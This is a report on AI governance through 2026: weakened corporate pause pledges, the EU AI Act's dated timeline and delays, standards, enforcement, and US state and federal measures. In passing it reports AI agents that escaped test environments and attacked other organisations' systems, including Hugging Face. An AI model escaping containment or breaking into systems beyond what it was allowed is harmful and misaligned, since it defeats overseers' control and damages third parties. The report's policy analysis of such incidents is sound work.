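| July 2026 | 5 of 9 | Four companies had weakened or dropped their pause pledges |

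The number of frameworks rose from three to five in seven months and has not grown since. The five companies with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Over the same period, all except xAI weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that commitment and relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

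Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It said the pause would also leave that developer less able to do safety research on the most capable models, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

The first argument depends on how close the competitors are. If a company leads by L months and pauses for P months, the first model with the dangerous capability arrives later by

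delay = min(L, P)

If the competitor doesn't slow down too, a six-month pause by a company with a two-month lead delays that model by only two months, because the competitor then builds it. With a one-year lead, the same pause delays it by the full six months. The delay could be much longer if the pause leads the competitor to slow down or gives a government time to act.

The reviewers called the weakened pledges "moving goalposts" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They want Anthropic to reverse its change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has served on every panel, objects that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

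If every company agreed to pause only if it had a significant lead, none would have to stop in a close race, when they are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic's reasoning may be right for one company acting alone, but it is a strong argument for rules that bind all of them.

Even the old pledges gave limited protection. In July 2025, the reviewers found that no company had specified pause thresholds that outsiders could verify, or a reliable way to enforce them. A company can still hold back after weakening its pledge, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders can plan around a clear commitment more easily than around case-by-case decisions.

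Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose throughout this period, from D+ to C, C+ and finally B-, even though the company had dropped the pledge before the last grade. A change in the grading method may help explain this. In 2024, "conditional pauses" was a separate indicator. From July 2025, the domain had four broader indicators, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. A company can improve its grade by describing its risks and procedures in more detail, even if it gives up its firmest promise.

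### Effort, disclosure and results

Most of the index covers what companies do and disclose, with the main exception being the current harms category, which includes models' results on safety benchmarks. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. For example, reviewers can give a company credit for publishing interpretability research, but they don't test whether the methods in that research would find a dangerous fault.

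OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in July 2026 because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. The Hugging Face incident began that same month, too late to affect the grade. The incident shows that a company can test for many dangers and still fail to contain the system it is testing, though it doesn't mean the reviewers were wrong about OpenAI's effort.

A company's grade can also rise even though one of its safety practices has disappeared. In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to run a trial with human participants to see whether its model would help people make biological weapons. By December, the Future of Life Institute listed the lack of such a trial in Anthropic's latest risk assessment as a deterioration. Anthropic's risk-assessment score still rose from 2.50 to 3.18 because it also covers five other indicators.

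A company can improve and still get a low grade if the standard is very demanding. Russell has said he wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, as is required for nuclear reactors. A company that reduced this risk from one in ten to one in a thousand would have made the world much safer, but it could still deserve a D by Russell's standard because the risk would be 100,000 times too high.

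Reviewers' expectations may also rise as models become more capable and new rules appear, even though the institute asks them to grade on an absolute scale. In December 2025, the institute gave them the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a reference point. If practice improves as much as expectations rise, the grade stays flat. That could be the right result for readiness, because the requirement has risen too, but it makes the grade a poor measure of how fast practice is improving. Nobody has measured how far the reviewers' expectations have moved.

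The institute could check whether its grading standard has risen by having its current reviewers regrade the December 2024 evidence. If they gave Anthropic 1.60 for the practices that earned it 2.13 at the time, the standard would have risen by about half a point. Anthropic's improvement by July 2026, measured against the current standard, would then be 1.06 points instead of 0.53.

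## The EU AI Act as a dated record of regulatory pace

Companies can weaken their own safety frameworks whenever they choose, and four had done so by July 2026. A law is harder to drop, but it takes longer to write and put into effect. The EU AI Act is a good case for measuring how long, because official documents date most of its steps to the day. Those dates give elapsed times but not a growth rate, because the EU started with no AI law.

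### The stages of a rule

A legislature can adopt a rule and bring it into force long before the rule becomes applicable, which is when companies have to comply. Companies may still not know how to comply until standards or a code of practice give the details, and some may ignore the rule until an authority can punish them. Even an enforced rule may have little effect, so the last stage is evidence that companies behave differently because of it.

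The Act is at different stages for general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and those that act as safety components in regulated products.

| Stage | Duties for general-purpose models | Duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Added after the original proposal | 21 April 2021 |
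| Adopted | 13 June 2024 | 13 June 2024 |
| In force | 1 August 2024 | 1 August 2024 |
| Applicable | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Supported by standards or a code | Code of practice, July 2025 | One standard, since 14 October 2026 |
| Enforced | Powers since 2 August 2026 | Not yet |
| Shown to change conduct | Weak evidence | Not yet |

Most of these dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The Act's first bans, on practices such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring, began to apply on 2 February 2025. According to the Commission's timeline, enforcement of these bans began 18 months later, on the same day as enforcement of the Act's duties for AI models.

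The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, and that Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. Counting from the proposal therefore overstates how long the EU took to respond to these models. The duties for these models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the Commission's power to enforce them began 44 months after the release.

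### Elapsed months and capability doublings

The number of capability doublings in m months is m/D, where D is the doubling time in months. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubles about every seven months, and later estimates are closer to four. The table uses both and counts whole months from the proposal.

| Step | Date | Months since proposal | Doublings if D = 7 | Doublings if D = 4 |
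|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act adopted | 13 June 2024 | 37 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 | 6.4 | 11.3 |
| Model duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| Commission can enforce model duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| High-risk duties apply to listed uses | 2 December 2027 | 79 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| High-risk duties apply to products | 2 August 2028 | 87 | 12.4 | 21.8 |

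Nine doublings are a 512-fold increase, and 15.8 are an increase of more than 50,000-fold. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because the four-month doubling time describes recent models and not those of 2021. If the time horizon doubled every seven months until the Act entered into force and every four months afterwards, it doubled 5.6 + 6 = 11.6 times before the Commission could enforce the model duties, which is roughly a 3,000-fold increase.

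The doublings measure how much AI systems changed while the EU was writing and phasing in its rules, but not how outdated the rules became. A ban on social scoring doesn't need to be stricter when agents can work for longer, but a rule on containing agents may need to be much stricter.

### The 2026 delay

The Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that work to designate national authorities and publish standards had already fallen behind. Parliament and the Council signed the amending law on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

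FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the original date for AI in regulated products as 2 August 2027. The slip can be calculated for both groups:

| High-risk duties | Original date | New date | Slip | Months from entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 24, now 40 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months | 36, now 48 |

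The 16-month delay is long enough for 2.3 doublings at the slower rate of capability growth and four at the faster one. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties for listed uses were 24 months away. In August 2026 they were still 16 months away, so the wait had shortened by only eight months in two years.

According to the amending law, the deadlines were delayed mainly because the standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Parliament and the Council write that keeping the old dates would have raised costs by more than an early start could justify. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, adds that industry and member states had complained about the pace because companies didn't know how to prove they were following the law.

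These are good reasons for some delay, but a company can legally comply without standards by showing in other ways that it manages risks and tests its system properly. Compliance is more expensive and less certain when standards are missing.

Foxxe Labs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* reports a civil society warning that the postponement could substantially weaken AI governance at a pivotal time. It names no group, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the objection was. The objection has more weight because a company that sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

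Suppose a company launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale, but the new one lets it sell the same tool to private employers for years without complying. For such products, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. Frequent updates to AI products should limit this effect, although companies might avoid redesigns so that they keep the exemption.

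The Commission had first proposed a flexible date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties would have applied at most six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Late standards could therefore have delayed the duties automatically. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so another delay requires another law, but companies could again face duties without the standards they were expecting.

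The Omnibus also changed what the Act requires. Companies previously had to ensure their staff's understanding of AI and now have to support it. Machinery will have its own AI rules, which the Commission has to bring into application by August 2028. However, Parliament and the Council tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

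### Standards that took as long as the statute

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the corresponding legal duty unless evidence shows otherwise.

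A Council of the EU presentation shows how the timetable slipped. In May 2023, before the Act was law, the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. That would have left companies 16 months to use them before the high-risk duties applied. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, which left companies no time. The presentation projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so the standards could still have arrived after the duties applied.

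In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would skip the final formal vote if a public consultation had a positive result. They would hold comments from that consultation for the next version of the standard. The organisations called the change exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that critics thought the smaller drafting group and compressed steps weakened the principle of consensus. Some of the drafters argued that the process was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

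The faster procedure has produced one standard that companies can use under the Act. EN 18286 describes a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure it follows the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The presumption of conformity covers Article 17, on quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). A company that follows EN 18286 could therefore still have no harmonised standard for its training data or its system's accuracy.

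The first standard took legal effect 41 months after the Commission requested it, while the plan allowed 23 months for delivering the whole set. The last three of those 41 months came after adoption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act before referring to it in the Official Journal. If the remaining standards also take three months after adoption, CEN and CENELEC have to adopt them by the start of September 2027 for them to be ready when the duties for listed uses apply. Companies would need them earlier than that to redesign a product.

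The standards process has drawn complaints about openness as well as speed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, asked for more openness about how the standards organisations work. More openness may slow the drafting, but much of the Act's practical meaning depends on the standards, and outsiders have little chance to correct a standard they can't follow as it develops.

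### National authorities and the AI Office

Member states had to designate authorities to enforce the Act by 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission still warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on governments designating them properly and giving them enough resources. In October 2026, Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant who teaches at Tallinn University of Technology, said that member states were still setting them up, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). Germany had its framework by November, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) listed the Federal Network Agency as the central authority and the financial regulator as the supervisor of AI in banking and insurance.

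The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The list of safety organisations from September 2025 gives a figure of 50 for the office, but it was meant to include only people working on safety, so comparing it with the total of 145 doesn't give a growth rate.

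The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which would increase total staff by 26%, if the EU's 2027 budget allows it. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has also advertised about 40 contract positions in two of the office's units, some of which may be among the 38. The need for staff is also growing, because the Omnibus extended the office's responsibility to more AI systems built on a company's own models, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The law also includes a request for the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts, but this is in the introductory recitals, which don't create a duty by themselves.

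Outside experts can make up for some of the shortage. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists advises the office and national authorities. Enforcement began a year after the EU's deadline for setting up the panel, and by then the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, a code of practice partly fills the role that standards have for high-risk systems. Independent experts started drafting it in autumn 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties for these models took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models that may pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

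Signing is voluntary. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which she calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A developer that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

The code gives less legal protection than a harmonised standard. The Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't provide a presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission and member states have assessed as adequate. It also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a binding act. The code arrived on time partly because it didn't need to have the legal effect of a standard.

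A second code, on labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories by August 2026. The larger number mostly reflects how many organisations produce such content, and six major signatories could matter more to frontier safety than 180 companies that label images.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model providers days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, nevertheless called Europe's response to the attack "silence".

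The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. The earlier date is more likely for at least some of them, since Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests on the 26th. The office therefore took about three weeks to send its first requests.

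The Commission sent two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. That set alone involves roughly one company for each member of the office's regulation and compliance team.

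A company that gives misleading answers can face a fine, and incomplete answers can lead the office to evaluate the model. Still, a request for information comes before formal proceedings. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. Regnier's claim of full enforcement was too strong, because the high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027.

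In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents in which their agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

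The case may depend on whether the Act covers what happened, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. This helps it find out what a developer is building, but having that power doesn't prove that the developer broke a duty. If the exemption applies, the Act would not cover an incident that closely matches two of the systemic risks the Commission lists, cyber offence and loss of control.

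Even if proceedings open in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. In that time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Commission would investigate the conduct of older models while people used newer ones. The investigation could still change how OpenAI tests its next model, which matters more than the age of the model it investigates.

Politics may affect the pace too. US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the rules are enforced for years. She wants the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models without waiting for a major incident.

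The evidence that the Act has changed companies' conduct is weak. A year after the duty to provide summaries began to apply, 30 or more were still missing from many providers, although the Act gives models already on the market until August 2027. The five companies with safety frameworks published fuller versions as the Act's deadlines approached, but American deadlines were approaching too. A rule can also change conduct without preventing much harm. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, points out that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot, so a company could label every conversation and still leave users open to manipulation.

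### Does law always lag behind technology?

The AI Act gives plenty of support to the "pacing problem", the claim that technology changes faster than law can keep up. The 2021 proposal had no rules for the general-purpose models that became the centre of the debate within two years. Something similar may be happening with agents. The European Commission has described its regulatory thinking about them as "only preliminary", because developments are recent and fast.

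But law does not always lag. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applied from August 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Legislators didn't have to foresee that attack, because the duty they wrote covers large-scale harm even from causes nobody specified in advance. The power to punish a breach, however, arrived just after the attack.

A common reply to the pacing problem is that governments can write broad duties into a statute and put the details in codes, standards and technical thresholds, which they can update more quickly. The Act's record supports this only in part:

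| Instrument | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 39 |
| First harmonised standard | Request, May 2023 | Legal effect, October 2026 | 41 |
| Code of practice for models | Drafting begins, autumn 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | About 10 |
| Omnibus amendments | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 |

The code took much less time to produce than the original statute, while the first standard took slightly more. Amending the statute took the least time, perhaps because a firm deadline was approaching and a postponement is easier to draft than a new system of regulation. Fast procedures can be used to weaken protection as easily as to strengthen it.

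Technical thresholds also need updating. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the threshold. The Commission says the threshold is under review. Changing it would be much simpler than rewriting the duties attached to it, but the old figure applies until it is changed.

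Faster capability growth also leaves less time for each change in the law. At a seven-month doubling time, the 39 months from the Act's proposal to its entry into force contained 5.6 doublings. At a four-month doubling time, the same number of doublings would take 22 months, so the EU would have to finish within that time to keep the same pace relative to capabilities. The Omnibus shows that the EU can pass amendments faster than that, but nobody has shown that it can write a whole new framework so quickly.

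Legislators also chose some of the lag. Of the 63 months between the proposal and the Commission's enforcement powers, 24 came after the Act was in force, because legislators wanted to give companies and authorities time to prepare. They gave much less time for the ban on non-consensual sexual images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, about four months after the Omnibus took effect, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until January. The ban shows that legislators can make a rule apply before all the supporting documents are ready, although a narrow ban is easier to introduce quickly than duties that need evaluators and technical standards.

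## Laws and state capacity outside the EU

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 51 months after the law was proposed. California's SB 53, a much narrower law, took 12 months. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow SB 53 closely, so three American states now have laws on frontier models, but there is no federal law.

### Three state laws

All three laws use the same thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

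The laws aim to prevent catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, an incident must also involve an AI model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Duties apply | Months from bill to duty | Doublings if D = 4 |
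|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 | 3.0 |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Illinois SB 315: registration | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Illinois SB 315: frameworks and audits | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 23 | 5.8 |

The introduction dates for California and New York come from Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois is harder to date because three documents could count as the start. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* shows that SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a lending law. The table counts from a separate bill, SB 3312, which appears in the Illinois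 General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). In May 2026, its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed an amendment that replaced the lending text of SB 315 with AI rules, and the legislature passed the amended bill 18 days later. The audit duty therefore took 35 months counting from SB 315, 23 from SB 3312, or 20 from the amendment.

The 12-month figure for California also excludes SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024 gives 23 months.

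Measuring from the date of the bill also makes governments that start late look faster. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the EU and California were about equally fast. The EU's model duties applied after 32 months and California's after 37, but California could enforce its duties immediately, while the Commission had to wait until month 44. New York's duties will apply after 49 months and Illinois's audit requirements after 61.

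### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they apply recognised standards and best practices. It also protects whistleblowers and creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, according to the Office of the Governor of California (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California, but 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

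New York also goes further by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write additional rules, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes. All three laws require large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries could be valuable because most of the intrusions disclosed in 2026 began in tests or internal use.

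Many of the other requirements make existing practice compulsory. In New York, a system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published frameworks by July 2026, and a legal duty makes those frameworks harder to withdraw. New York can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can weaken the framework first. Illinois requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which would make dropping a pause pledge more visible but would not prevent it.

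The maximum penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's governor negotiated amendments that cut them by 90%. The limits are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. Under the EU's 3% rule, the same company could face a fine of up to $600 million.

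The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In New York and Illinois, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception of the developer counts if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face isn't known to have injured anyone, so a similar attack might be reportable only if the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that showed such a risk. The number of reports under these laws could therefore stay near zero in a year with many serious intrusions.

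### Who will do the audits?

From January 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this goes significantly further than the California and New York laws. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

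The audit checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. This is useful because outsiders can currently rarely tell whether a company follows its own framework. But a developer whose framework promises only a few weak tests can pass by running them, so passing is evidence that the company did what it said it would do but doesn't show that its model is safe.

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and many safety researchers have never done a formal audit. Two California laws signed in 2026 may help. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. It was introduced in February 2025 and has an effective date of January 2027, about 22 months later. The office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, says these organisations will have to show expertise,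 credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the organisations could judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum, which the Illinois audits are not required to do. They will need criteria for that judgment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best with a defined set of expectations. European standards bodies have delivered one harmonised standard in 41 months, so auditors in 2028 may have to begin without agreed tests.

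### The federal accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a scheme under which developers can let the government examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as one page long.

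The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January.

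If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have outside auditors three months after signing and a year before Illinois requires them. That would make the accord the fastest of the measures discussed here to be put into practice. It is also the easiest to abandon, because no agency can fine a company that misses a date, and it does not bind developers that haven't signed it.

Older laws could put binding pressure on AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several of them for unfair or deceptive practices. A new Super Intelligence Force, with the FTC's chairman as a vice chair, is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. It was created on 4 October 2026 and was due to report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

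### Will Congress override the states?

A federal statute can preempt, or override, state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

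Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had covered their draft in June. The act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

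Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues for one consistent national standard, saying that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. That argument is stronger for laws on everyday uses of AI than for these three, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objects to the three-year bar because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years. If it doubles every seven months, it would grow 35-fold.

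The bill has since moved towards the states' position. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. Illinois could then probably keep its audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties want the federal government to handle national and international risks, while states keep authority over how people use AI in areas the states already oversee.

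Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027 with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so a strong statute would need either many Republican votes or the signature of Trump, who has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. Even a bill introduced in January that moved at California's pace would not impose duties until January 2028.

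### China and the United Kingdom

China has no single law like the AI Act. Its regulators have issued narrower rules on recommendation algorithms (in force from March 2022), synthetic images and audio (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025). The generative AI rules took effect about four months after the draft was published, and the labelling rules took about a year.

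That is faster than most of the American laws, and Chinese regulators don't need a legislature to pass each rule. But the speed is weak evidence about frontier safety, because the rules mainly govern content and services offered to the public. The 2023 measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they would not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test.

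The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a frontier AI bill, so its bill-to-duty time is undefined. More than two years have passed since that announcement, which is longer than California needed for SB 53, even counting from the earlier bill that was vetoed. The UK has focused on testing models instead.

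### Counts of laws and a readiness index

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, found that American states passed 49 AI-related laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024. That gives a growth rate of r = ln(131/49) = 0.98 per year and a doubling time of about eight and a half months. CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and also 131 enacted. The matching totals don't establish that growth stopped in 2025, because the two organisations compiled their lists separately and may have defined "AI" differently.

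Even a consistent count of laws would give a law on political deepfakes the same weight as SB 53. The count can also rise when a new law weakens protection. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one based on notifying people. The replacement would add one to a count of enacted laws, although the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The RAISE Act could count as two laws, since the governor signed the original in December 2025 and a milder amendment in March 2026.

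Despite their name, national readiness indices usually measure something other than how ready countries are to govern AI. The British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which scores how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services. The 2021 to 2024 editions scored each country out of 100 on its government, technology sector, and data and infrastructure.

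| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
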